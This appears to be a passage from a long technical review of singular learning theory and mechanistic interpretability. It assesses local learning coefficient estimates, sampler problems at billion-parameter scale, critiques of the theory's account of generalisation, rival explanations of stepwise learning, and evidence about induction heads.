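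None of this shows that the geometry causes the changes. The researchers left that question to future work. An earlier title of their paper included the word "drives", but the published version is called *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*.

### Stages in which the LLC falls

The LLC fell in three of the stages above, although it should rise in the standard example of a Bayesian phase transition, which moves from a simple solution to a more complicated one with a lower loss. A plausible mechanism in the regression model is that once many normalisation weights are zero, the network's output depends on only a few directions in its activations, and many other parameters stop affecting it. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the drop, but they have no comparable explanation for the third stage of the language model.

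The free energy formula allows the LLC to fall while the loss stays the same, but the regression model was still improving on typical problems while its LLC fell. If the later solution had both a lower loss and a lower λ, the two main terms of the formula would favour it at every sample size, so they would not explain why the network reached it only after 40,000 steps. The delay would have to come from the smaller terms or from the path that gradient descent takes. Hoogland and colleagues call a full theoretical account of these stages an open problem.

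The formula better explains another pattern, in which a network learns a general solution and later replaces it with a specialised one. If the specialised solution is more accurate on the training data but more complicated, a learner should prefer the general one at first and switch as the data accumulate. Carroll and colleagues (2025) study this pattern in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. The explanation is testable because it requires the LLC to rise when the general solution disappears. It therefore can't explain the late stages of Hoogland and colleagues' regression model, which lost some generality while its LLC fell.

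### How close are these estimates to λ?

Two choices in the language model experiment make it unlikely that the estimates are close to λ in absolute terms.

One is the temperature, which sets nβ, the weight that the estimator gives to the data. The default nβ is about 72,000 for a million samples. Hoogland and colleagues found that such a large value forces the sampler to take very small steps, so they replaced n with the batch size of 100, which lowers nβ to about 22. In the earlier example with the loss a·u², if the spring stiffness is 100, a direction counts for half its proper value when a = 100/(2nβ). That is about 0.0007 at the default setting and about 2.3 at theirs. Their estimate therefore leaves out most of the contribution from directions that are steep enough to count at the default setting. It could also change because some directions had become steeper, which would not change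 λ.

The other is that they applied the estimator throughout training, although the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* gives a formula for the error this can cause. Suppose the loss is ½(u − 0.2)², for which λ is 1/2, and training has reached only u = 0. With nβ and the stiffness both at 100, the estimate is −1.25. It is negative because the sampler finds settings with lower loss than its starting point, which brings the average loss below the starting loss. Hoogland and colleagues reported that a strong enough spring gave them stable estimates throughout training, but stability doesn't show that the estimates are correct.

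These problems matter less if the estimates are used only for comparison. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), Wang, Hoogland and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the estimated values are accurate for transformers, but they have reason to trust the order of the estimates.

### The learning coefficient of a single head

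Wang and colleagues studied the same two-layer language model, estimating the LLC of one attention head at a time while holding all the other weights fixed. They reused the five stages from the earlier study, which had set the boundaries using the whole model's LLC, so their new evidence is about the heads.

The researchers sorted the attention heads into types without using the LLC. Some heads attend mainly to the previous word or the current one, and others are induction heads. The researchers called the rest "multigram" heads, because removing one tends to harm the prediction of common word sequences. They then ran a clustering algorithm on each head's LLC curve over training, and the clusters matched the types. In the second layer, heads with a higher LLC also tended to have memorised more sequences, while those with a lower LLC followed simple rules such as matching brackets.

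This was a reasonably severe test, since the curves could easily have failed to match the types of head. But the multigram category includes every head that doesn't fit elsewhere, which made the test easier to pass. The network is also one of the best understood in interpretability, so the experiment shows that the method can recover known distinctions, but not that it would find unknown ones in a larger model.

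A second experiment came closer to a discovery. The researchers measured each head's LLC on computer code instead of the usual mixture of text. Because code repeats variable names and syntax, they expected induction heads to have a higher LLC on code, and heads that store phrases rare in code to have a lower one. Both expectations were correct. The two induction heads had almost the same LLC on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code, which suggested that it had specialised in patterns common in code. When the researchers removed each head in turn, the examples where predictions suffered most from losing the head with the higher LLC on code contained more punctuation and special characters.

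Here the LLC led to a hypothesis about a particular head, and a different method supported it. That support came largely from reading selected examples, which is weaker evidence than a difference measured over a whole data set.

Wang and colleagues also measured the heads' LLCs on text patterns generated by a one-layer transformer, which can learn only simple word sequences. From about the third stage, these LLCs fell relative to those on ordinary text. This was easy to explain for several heads, which had switched to other functions. The drop in the first layer's multigram heads was surprising, and it led the researchers to evidence for a circuit in which heads in both layers are used together to process more complex sequences.

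### Susceptibilities

Measuring a head on code instead of text replaces the data completely. A susceptibility, by contrast, measures the response to a very small change. Suppose that a fraction h of the training text is replaced by code, and write Δ(w) for the loss on code minus the loss on the original text at parameter setting w. The loss then becomes ℓ(w) + hΔ(w). Let φ(w) be some quantity that depends on one part of the network, and average it over the parameter settings that the sampler visits. Differentiating that average with respect to h, at h = 0, gives

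rate of change of average φ = −nβ · Cov(φ, Δ).

The covariance on the right is over samples from the original distribution, so researchers can predict how φ will respond to new data without retraining the network. If the settings that raise φ also tend to make the model worse at code, adding code will lower φ.

The formula holds in a one-parameter case where the loss is u²/2, Δ = u, φ = u, and there is no spring. The variance of u is 1/(nβ), so the formula gives a rate of −1. This matches the new loss, u²/2 + hu, which has its minimum at u = −h.

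Repeating this for many heads and many kinds of text gives a table of responses, and heads with similar rows presumably have related functions. *Structural Inference* (Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses susceptibilities to interpret small language models, and *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon and colleagues, 2026) looks for clusters among them. Other researchers hope to use susceptibilities to steer training.

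Like the LLC, a susceptibility describes parameter settings near the trained ones. If the sampler moves too far from them, the covariance measures the response of a different, damaged network.

### An independent test at a billion parameters

Researchers had already estimated LLCs for language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but they had no known mechanism in those models to compare the estimates with. Three researchers at UCLA supplied one in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied the 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 multilayer perceptrons) of Pythia-1B, an open language model with 154 saved training checkpoints. The task was to close nested brackets of several types.

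They identified the circuit by interventions alone, without looking at the geometry. It has 26 components, which encode the current bracket, update a record of the brackets still open, read off which type must close next, choose the matching bracket, and shape the final prediction. The best evidence for the circuit is that removing the directions that carry the record of open brackets cut the model's accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random sets of the same number of directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%.

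The researchers then asked whether the components that matter most to the prediction are also the ones whose weights are most tightly constrained. They moved one component's weights by small random amounts and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If r is the typical size of the move, the average change is approximately

r²A + r⁴B.

A is half the trace of the Fisher information, the sum of the curvatures in all directions. B describes how the loss departs from a simple parabola. If only the parabola matters, the LLC estimate is

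½ · Σ sμ/(1 + sμ),

where the sum runs over the component's directions, μ is the curvature in each, and s is nβ divided by the stiffness of the spring. This is the earlier result for a·u², added up over many directions. What it measures depends strongly on s, as a component with three directions shows:

| Curvature μ | Contribution at s = 0.001 | Contribution at s = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0455 | 0.500 |
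| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 0.000005 | 0.495 |

At the small value, the estimate is nearly proportional to the Fisher trace, and about 99% of it comes from the steepest direction. At the large value, the estimate is a count of directions that hardly depends on how steep they are, which is closer to what λ means.

### Did geometry and mechanism agree?

At the final checkpoint, the researchers ranked all 144 components by their estimated LLC and by how much removing each one changed the predictions. The rank correlation was 0.64, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relation. On natural text containing brackets, it was 0.16, and among the attention heads alone it was slightly negative.

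The drop is less informative than it looks because the natural text supplied only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic test, and the researchers had not identified the circuit used on natural text. The correlations also depend on how weight changes are measured. The main experiment scaled each change to the typical size of the weights around it. When the researchers used the same absolute scale for every weight, the correlations were 0.86 on synthetic brackets and 0.56 on natural text. The true λ would be the same under either scale, so this dependence is a sign that the estimates are far from λ.

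They also tested whether the Fisher trace and the effect of removing a component change at the same times throughout training. They correlated the changes between neighbouring checkpoints, adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights, and the training step. The median correlation was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of the components. A new set of brackets gave a similar result.

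However, much of this agreement comes from a trend across the whole model. The researchers also compared each component's geometry with the typical effect of removing a component and with the effect of removing another component chosen at random.

| Measure of geometry | Its own component's effect | The typical effect | A random other component's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
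| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Sensitivity to scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

A component's Fisher trace follows the typical effect almost as closely as it follows that component's own effect, so it is a better guide to when the model is changing than to which component is responsible. The measure in the last row is specific to the component, but its high figure is unsurprising because removing a component means scaling its output to zero, and the measure describes the beginning of that scaling.

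The count of constrained directions is the most interesting measure for singular learning theory, but its correlation with the component's own effect was only 0.09 for the 26 components inside the circuit, where it was most needed, compared with 0.47 for the 118 outside it. The researchers suggest that a circuit component becomes more important by acting more strongly along directions that the data had already constrained. In their simple example, a model's output is sθ plus random noise of fixed size. λ is 1/2 for every positive s, but the effect of setting θ to zero grows with s². A component can therefore become far more important without any change in λ, so someone using λ to watch for a dangerous ability could miss its growth.

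A component's geometry can also change because other parts of the network change. The Fisher traces fell early in training, but most were rising again after about step 8,000 of 143,000. By combining weights from different checkpoints, the researchers traced the rise to the layers before the component, which had changed its input. Changes to the component's own weights would have lowered its trace slightly. A rising LLC for one head is therefore weak evidence that the head itself has learned something.

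Another difficulty is that components can partly substitute for one another, as the eight heads in Pythia's first layer do. Removing all eight together can do far more damage than removing each one separately would add up to. Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated with changes in the sum of the separate effects (0.71) but not with changes in the joint effect (0.03). However, the theory correctly predicted that the group's joint LLC estimate would be lower than the sum of the individual estimates, and it was 5.8% lower.

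### The sampler leaves the trained network behind

The UCLA researchers limited the sampler to a region of weights in which the model's predictions stay almost the same, for example with accuracy changing by no more than two percentage points. They then ran SGLD, the standard sampler, on five components and on the full model at four checkpoints, with two chains of samples for each. They tried the settings recommended in the standard software, the settings from their own larger survey, and an extremely strong pull back toward the starting weights.

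| Setting | Final movement, relative to typical weight size | Chains ending inside the region | Full model's loss on closing brackets (1.38 before sampling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, small steps | 3.0 times | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Standard, large steps | 6.9 times | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| Larger survey | 4.8 times | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Very stiff spring | 0.08 times | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

Guessing evenly among Pythia's 50,304 possible tokens would give a loss of about 10.8, so the survey's sampler had destroyed nearly all of the full model's ability to predict tokens. With small standard steps the loss fell, because the sampler was in effect training the model further on the test brackets. Under the standard settings, the LLC estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases, though λ cannot be negative.

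Tightening the spring doesn't solve the problem. Holding the weights within about 5% of their typical size requires a stiffness of around 700,000, compared with the standard 100. A spring that stiff outweighs the effect of the data, so the samples contain almost no information about the loss. The researchers therefore used other sampling methods and discarded samples outside the region.

The survey also showed how an LLC curve can mislead. For the full model, the estimates over training had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the loss. This could happen if sampling ruins the model at every checkpoint. The loss after sampling is then always about the same, so subtracting the loss before sampling gives an upside-down copy of the loss curve. The resemblance was much weaker after step 2,000, so this isn't the whole explanation, but it could easily produce an impressive curve early in training.

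### Inside the region, ordinary curvature is nearly enough

When the researchers kept the samples where predictions were preserved, the parabola accounted for almost all of the change in predictions and of the LLC estimate. When they moved the weights by about 2.5% of their typical size, the actual change in predictions differed from the parabola's by a median of 0.04%. At s = 10,000, with a spring that allowed movements of about half that size, effects beyond curvature typically made up about 0.03% of the LLC estimate.

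This is a serious challenge because singular learning theory is supposed to capture what curvature leaves out, such as directions in which the loss rises like u⁴ and minima with corners or crossings. If those contribute so little, researchers could use the Fisher information instead. The sum in the formula above is half the "effective number of parameters" that David MacKay proposed in 1992.

The estimate also never settled on a value. It grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase in s, as more shallow directions began to count. There was no clear gap between the directions that mattered and those that didn't, so the component had no definite effective dimension at any setting the researchers could measure.

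These results are consistent with Watanabe's theorems. Almost any smooth loss looks like a parabola close enough to a minimum, and the researchers chose the region to keep movements short. They also measured changes from the model's own predictions, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum. The theorems describe the limit of unlimited data, where even a tiny departure from a parabola can determine λ. When the researchers sampled closer to that limit, with nβ at 100,000 or more, many of their chains failed the convergence checks.

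### What this implies for the small transformers

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* did not retest the earlier results, which came from models hundreds of times smaller. Hoogland and colleagues did use a spring stiffness of 100 for their language model. By itself, such a spring lets each weight move by about 0.1 in either direction. Whether that is too far depends on the size of the weights and how strongly the loss constrains them, so finding out would require checking the small model's predictions during sampling.

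The regression model's LLC fell while its performance on typical problems was still improving, so the stages at least don't simply mirror the loss, with the LLC rising whenever the loss falls. The head types also match the LLC curves, whatever the estimates turn out to measure.

The UCLA survey offers some support for sampling outside the region. Estimates made this way tracked how the model developed one part of bracket matching, its record of how far back the last open bracket was. After adjusting for loss, weight size and training step, the median correlation over training was 0.46, higher than for any strictly local measure. The correlation for changes between neighbouring checkpoints was only 0.02, so the estimates followed the general course of development but didn't show when each step happened.

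This fits Hoogland and colleagues' finding that the LLC showed stage boundaries that curvature did not. SGLD may be useful because it measures how well a network still performs after fairly large changes to its parameters. If so, the successes are weaker evidence for singular learning theory than they seemed, because the theory justifies the estimate only for parameters close to the trained solution.

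The UCLA result also comes from only one model and one synthetic task. The model's accuracy on that task is about 60%, mostly because it opens a new bracket where the test expects it to close one. The identified directions preserve about 76% of the model's preference for the right closing bracket over a wrong one, so the account of the circuit is incomplete. The researchers also did not test whether plateaus in the LLC mark stages in Pythia. The most useful next experiment would be to repeat the analysis of the 3-million-parameter model with samples confined to the region where the theory's predictions hold. If the same boundaries appeared, they would reflect the local geometry that the theory describes. Otherwise, the stages would need a different explanation.

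## Does singular learning theory explain generalisation better than its rivals?

Singular learning theory gives a good explanation of how a model with more parameters than data points can generalise at all. It doesn't explain why neural networks in particular generalise so well, as Murfet conceded in 2023. Its rivals don't fully explain this either, but one of them predicts when a simple network will learn each part of its task, which singular learning theory cannot do.

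### Skalse's argument

The best-known criticism is *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) by Joar Skalse, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked on generalisation. It compares two models. A polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points will usually predict new points badly, while a network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits will usually classify new digits well. Redundant parameters can't explain the difference, because the network can often fit the training images together with randomly labelled test images. It could therefore have learned a function that fits the training images but fails on new ones, yet training rarely produces one. A learner's preference among functions that fit the data equally well is called its *inductive bias*.

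Skalse then argues as follows:

1. To understand how a learner generalises, we must understand its inductive bias.
2. The inductive bias of a Bayesian learner depends on its prior and on its *parameter-function map*, which determines the function that each parameter setting computes.
3. Singular learning theory abstracts away from both.
4. Singular learning theory therefore can't explain generalisation.

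Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to the third premise. The learning coefficient λ depends on the data distribution, the prior and the parameter-function map, so the theory does take the map into account. Foré is right that the premise is false as Skalse worded it, but a weaker version is true. Watanabe's theorems hold for any map that meets their conditions, so they can't show by themselves that simple functions have a low λ in a neural network.

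### Can a complicated function have a lower λ?

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* supports the third premise with a model that has 15 parameters and computes polynomials up to degree 4. The constant term is a single parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two parameters, and so on up to the coefficient of x⁴, which is a product of five. The only data point is (1, 1). The constant function 1 and x⁴ both fit it, and most people would guess the constant. Skalse claims that x⁴ has the lower λ because the parameters around it can move in more directions without changing the function.

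This claim is mistaken. If the inputs vary enough to determine all five coefficients, each coefficient contributes 1/2 to λ, whether its correct value is 0 or 1. Every polynomial in the family therefore has λ = 5/2. But the multiplicity m is 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴, so slightly more of the parameter space lies close to the constant.

A simpler model, similar to Lau and colleagues' lookup-table example, does what Skalse wanted. Let

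f(x) = x⁴ + θ³(1 − x⁴).

Every value of θ fits the point (1, 1). At θ = 0 the function is x⁴, and the loss relative to x⁴ grows like θ⁶, so λ = 1/6. At θ = 1 the function is the constant 1, and λ = 1/2. Every θ between −0.1 and 0.1 keeps θ³ within 0.001 of 0. The range that keeps θ³ within 0.001 of 1 is about 300 times narrower. A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior would therefore favour x⁴ over the constant function.

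Murfet did not work out λ for Skalse's polynomials, but he agreed that some model of this kind exists. He replied that λ was never meant to measure a function's complexity independently of the model. Skalse agreed that his example was pathological and that a low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks. They disagreed little about the mathematics, and both accepted that the link between λ and simplicity in neural networks needs further assumptions.

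### Two puzzles about generalisation

In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet distinguished the question of how any overparameterised model can generalise from that of why neural networks do. He thinks the theory comes close to answering the first. Watanabe showed that a Bayesian learner's expected prediction error is approximately λ/n when the number of examples, n, is large. If Skalse's network were a regular model, λ would be 250,000, and the formula would give a very large error of 5 for 50,000 examples. If λ were only 500, the error would be 0.01. The formula isn't reliable at such a small n in the regular case, but it shows why the number of parameters can be a very poor guide to generalisation.

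Murfet conceded almost everything on the second question. The theory reduces it to why networks have a low λ on natural data, and he said he didn't know much about that. He had met people who wrongly believed the theory had solved the puzzle, and he agreed that popular posts about it had encouraged the mistake. He now valued the theory mainly for understanding phase transitions and emerging structure. Even so, the summary of the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* on FAR AI's website describes the theory as explaining why neural networks generalise.

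Skalse's objection to relying on unlimited data has only a partial answer. He argues that classical learning theory already shows that a learner of limited flexibility will generalise if it has enough data. A commenter replied that real networks perform far better than the classical bounds guarantee, so a sharper formula like λ/n could still be useful. Murfet regards the formula's accuracy with limited data as a question for experiments. Results from the toy model of superposition were encouraging at several hundred examples, but they don't settle the question for large language models.

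### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist who reviewed the 2023 plan for developmental interpretability, wrote that the theory lacked two things. The first was an extension from Bayesian learning to gradient descent or another practical algorithm, because exact Bayesian inference takes too much computation to carry out. The second was an account of what distinguishes neural architectures from other singular models.

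Skalse thinks the first gap matters little, because experiments suggest that gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling. Murfet considers the gap more serious. Another commenter, who had worked on modular addition, pointed out that networks that can learn the general solution sometimes memorise instead, and thought this couldn't be explained without distinguishing gradient descent from Bayesian sampling. Skalse replied that a Bayesian sampler would also find the memorising solution occasionally. The useful test would be to compare how often each process finds it.

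*Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests that the two processes are more similar than they look, because Khan and Rue derived stochastic gradient descent and many other training methods as approximations to one Bayesian rule. But an approximation can lose the preference for a low λ, so someone would still have to show that these methods keep it.

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) gives a more direct result. Larsson studies a process that moves down the training loss while noise pushes it equally in all directions. When the downhill pull is very strong, the process can move only among settings with zero loss. If the loss is u⁴v², these settings form a cross, with λ equal to 1/2 on the line v = 0 and 1/4 on the line u = 0.

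Noise keeps moving a process that starts on the line v = 0 slightly off it, and the loss pushes it back. The push is proportional to u⁴, so it weakens towards the centre of the cross, where the process can move further from the line. As a result, the process drifts towards the centre at an average speed of 2/u, which increases without limit as u shrinks. When it arrives, it moves onto the line with the lower λ and stays there. Training noise can thus favour low λ without Bayesian updating.

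Larsson calculated what the limiting motion should be but did not prove that the process converges to it. Noise in ordinary training is also stronger in some directions than others, and the result requires an analytic loss, which excludes networks with the common ReLU activation. Skalse raised a similar worry in 2023, arguing that a smooth loss can trap a random walk at a crossing where a loss with sharp edges would not. The most important limitation for generalisation is that Larsson's λ describes the loss on a fixed training set. A network that has memorised its data also has zero training loss, and the result doesn't imply that the memorising solution has a higher λ than the general one.

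In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model the late part of training as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that gradient descent settles into a version of the Bayesian posterior adjusted for the regions that training can reach. To test this, they trained many copies of a network on a small artificial data set and grouped the solutions into clusters. Gradient descent and the sampled posterior favoured different clusters, but the two distributions were almost identical after the adjustment. However, the adjustment has a free length scale, which they chose by how well the theory fitted the gradient descent solutions.

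Their other main test provides less evidence about λ than it appears to. The theory implies that a number d, which describes how freely gradient descent spreads, can't exceed λ. The researchers measured how far the weights had moved after time t, fitted the curve t^α, and set d = 2λα. With that definition, d is less than λ whenever α is below 1/2, whatever λ is. The test therefore shows only that the weights spread more slowly than in ordinary random motion.

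These results narrow Kosoy's first gap, but in 2026 Elliott and colleagues still called the connection between the theory and stages in ordinary training conjectural.

### What is special about neural networks?

There has been less progress on Kosoy's second piece. In 2023, Murfet could list only a few results about λ in particular architectures, including bounds for shallow ReLU networks and Aoyagi's forthcoming work on deep linear networks. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest λ among the best parameter settings, but as *From Global to Local* (2025) explains, it doesn't give λ at the others. Deep linear networks can also only compute linear functions, so results about them can't explain why a network would learn a simple curve rather than a complicated one.

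One commenter on Skalse's post sketched a more promising argument. Suppose a network with four hidden neurons is learning from data generated by a network with three. The learner has one more neuron than it needs, so some of its weights can vary without changing its function, which lowers λ. If fitting the data had required all four neurons, the weights would have had less freedom to vary. Skalse objected that this assumes the network's inductive bias already suits the world. The commenter replied that it assumes only that small networks describe the world well. That is still a substantial assumption, but the argument connects λ to a specific kind of simplicity in neural networks.

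Skalse's own explanation is that random parameters are exponentially more likely to give a function with a short description, and that gradient descent behaves roughly like random sampling among parameters that fit the data. There is some evidence for the second claim. According to *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), Valle-Pérez and colleagues estimated in 2018 how likely random sampling was to produce each function that fits the training data, and their estimates correlated well with how often gradient descent found the same function.

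The first part isn't specific to neural networks. Another commenter pointed out that any parameter-function map with a short description must give low probability to most very complicated functions. That includes the map for polynomials, which generalise badly in Skalse's opening comparison. A theory of generalisation needs to explain why neural networks give high probability to so many *useful* simple functions, and neither Skalse's account nor singular learning theory does.

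### Rival accounts of stepwise learning

A network can learn in steps without any change in a Bayesian posterior. In *saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, gradient descent starts with very small weights and passes close to a series of saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. Training slows near each saddle point until gradient descent escapes and the network learns something new.

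*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) gives an exact version. A linear network learns a matrix, which mathematicians can split into independent components of different strengths. If the starting size is ρ, the network learns a component of strength σ at about time

t = log(1/ρ) / (2σ).

When ρ is 10⁻⁶, components of strength 2, 1 and 0.5 appear after about 3.5, 6.9 and 13.8 units of training time. Squaring ρ to 10⁻¹² doubles each of these times.

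The free energy formula also suggests that a Bayesian learner will pick up the strongest component first. But leaving out a component of strength σ raises the loss in proportion to σ², so if each component adds about the same amount to λ, halving the strength roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. Halving the strength only doubles the training time, so on this rough calculation, training steps don't play the role of samples even in a linear network. The size of the starting weights also strongly affects the length of the plateaus but doesn't affect the posterior.

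Noise doesn't seem to make the Bayesian explanation work here. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* that the noise in stochastic gradient descent carries information about which component the network is learning but doesn't change the basic sequence of learning.

The saddle account also has gaps. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes proofs for linear networks and for some two-layer nonlinear ones with particular training data, but not for the whole training of deeper networks. Researchers have observed several plateaus in deep ReLU networks, but *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) analyses the first escape from a saddle. The account also concerns networks that become more complex as they learn, so it explains less than the free energy formula does when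 the LLC falls while the loss stays flat, as happened after grokking.

### Rival measures of complexity

Curvature is the simplest alternative to λ. According to Larsson, Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent near zero loss drifts towards flatter minima if the minima form a smooth surface. Curvature and λ should differ at singular minima, but they gave similar results in Pythia-1B when the weights moved only slightly.

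Description length is closely related to λ. By the volume law, halving the permitted excess loss divides the volume of acceptable settings by about 2^λ, so specifying one of them takes about λ more bits, or ten more if λ = 10. Murfet contrasts this with Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes a function and doesn't depend on how a network represents that function. Skalse's explanation is harder to test because it uses a loose version of Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can compute exactly.

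Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that singular learning theory gives the wrong answer even for Bayesian learning when a network has many parameters. His main example is modular addition, which physicists can analyse with *mean-field theory*, an approximation that treats each neuron as an independent draw from a common distribution. Mean-field theory implies that the free energy depends mainly on this distribution, with every neuron making a similar contribution, whereas singular learning theory would suggest that it comes from the volume around a single best solution. Vaintrob reports that experiments approximating Bayesian learning with noisy gradient descent confirm the mean-field prediction.

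Vaintrob's second example is the problem of writing a large matrix as a product of two smaller ones. In trained networks, the strength of the i-th component often falls roughly like i^(−0.4), so the tenth component is about 0.40 times as strong as the first, the hundredth 0.16 times and the thousandth 0.06 times. Singular learning theory makes a distinctive prediction if the weak components are exactly zero and the others are clearly larger, but here there is no such gap. Vaintrob says that treating the weak components as zero does not give even approximately the right free energy, though he leaves the full derivation for later.

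Watanabe's theorems remain true in both cases, because they assume that the number of parameters stays fixed while the data grow without limit. Vaintrob thinks large networks may never have enough data for the theorems to apply. He admires much of Timaeus's experimental work but thinks it measures general thermodynamic quantities, which would be meaningful even if singularities played no part. If he is right, a successful LLC experiment may support a statistical-physics view of learning without favouring singular learning theory over mean-field theory.

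### An experiment that would separate them

The theories differ most clearly about what should happen when researchers change the training method and keep the network and data the same.

| Theory | Why learning happens in steps | What makes a solution simple | Effect of changing the training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | The posterior moves to a more complex solution as data accumulate | Low λ | None on the posterior |
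| Saddle-to-saddle dynamics | Gradient descent slows down near saddles | Few active components | The steps can disappear |
| Flat minima | No specific prediction | Low curvature | Depends on the noise |
| Skalse's parameter-function map | No specific prediction | Short description | Small |

A good experiment would train two copies of a network from the same small starting weights, one with ordinary gradient descent and the other with spectral gradient descent, an idealised form of the Muon optimiser that gives every component of an update the same size. If the order of learning depends on which solutions have the most posterior probability, both copies should move from simple solutions to complex ones, but if it depends on saddles, only the copy trained with ordinary gradient descent should.

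*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes a mathematical analysis of two-layer linear networks, which it credits to Vasudeva and colleagues. In that analysis, ordinary gradient descent learns the components one at a time, while spectral gradient descent learns them together and avoids the saddles. This result favours the saddle account. Nobody appears to have run the full comparison in a nonlinear network, which would require tracking the LLC under both methods and sampling the posterior.

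A supporter of singular learning theory could accept the linear result, because the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis requires a counterpart in the posterior only for transitions that occur in training. But then the theory would not explain why one method produces steps and the other doesn't. The difference may also affect generalisation, since *To Use or not to Use Muon* raises the possibility that a network which learns everything at once relies more on misleading patterns in its training data. A large effect would also be a problem for Skalse's explanation, because he expects the training method to matter much less than the architecture.

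## Which claims of mechanistic interpretability have been confirmed?

Some circuits exist in many language models and do roughly what their discoverers claimed. The best example is the induction head. The broader claims about features have weaker support, because the main tool for finding features gives a partly different list each time someone trains it.

### Induction heads

Induction heads continue a pattern from earlier in a text. They depend on a second head in an earlier layer, which records at each word which word came before it. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches another "Mrs". The induction head uses this record to find a word that followed "Mrs", in this case "Dursley", and makes the model more likely to write it next.

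Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token in a text than the 50th. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.) In models with at least two layers, the difference in loss was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, then reached about 0.4 by 5 billion and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as early in it.

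Induction heads formed in the same short period. The models also began to make the mistakes that induction heads should cause. For example, in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

The timing alone doesn't show that the heads caused the improvement. As Olsson and colleagues acknowledged, the models might have learned at that point to combine layers in general, which would help with many other things too. One of their experiments counts against this explanation, at least in small models. An attention head decides where to look by comparing the current token with a *key* computed from each earlier token. The researchers changed the key at position j to

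s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁,

where the model learns the value of s, between 0 and 1. Each key can now carry information about the previous token, so a single layer is enough for an induction head. If induction heads are responsible for in-context learning, one-layer models should now acquire it, and they did. A one-layer model has no layers to combine, so the rival explanation did not predict this.

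"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports its most direct evidence from ablations. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all their in-context learning. The paper has no ablations for its largest models, where the evidence is correlational and in some cases comes from only 15 snapshots of training. It describes the claim about large models as preliminary.

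### What later work revised

The claim about large models depends on what "in-context learning" means. Most researchers use the term for few-shot learning, in which a model sees several worked examples of a task and then has to do the next one. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested this ability in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*. They compared induction heads with *function vector heads*, which carry a compact representation of the task. To find function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts. If the correct answer became more probable, the head carried information about the task.

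Induction heads and function vector heads hardly overlap, but heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other. Removing induction heads therefore also removes some of the heads that the task depends on. To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt kept the top 2% of one type while removing the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still reduced it a lot.

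On the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, however, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. So the original finding partly holds, but it doesn't explain the ability most people had in mind. Many function vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, but no function vector heads became induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the more complex function vector mechanism.

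Other researchers have made the sudden formation of induction heads more predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the heads appear after about

574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

training updates, where B is the number of texts in a batch and C is the length of each text in tokens. With texts of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates for batches of 16 and about 780 for batches of 512. The size of the model made no significant difference. Predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.986, for models with between 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

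Aoyama and colleagues' formula gives a usable forecast of when a network will change, which singular learning theory doesn't yet provide. But they obtained the formula by fitting a curve to training runs, so the correlation partly measures how well the curve fits. The theory of circuits doesn't predict the formula's exponents, 0.37 and 0.62.

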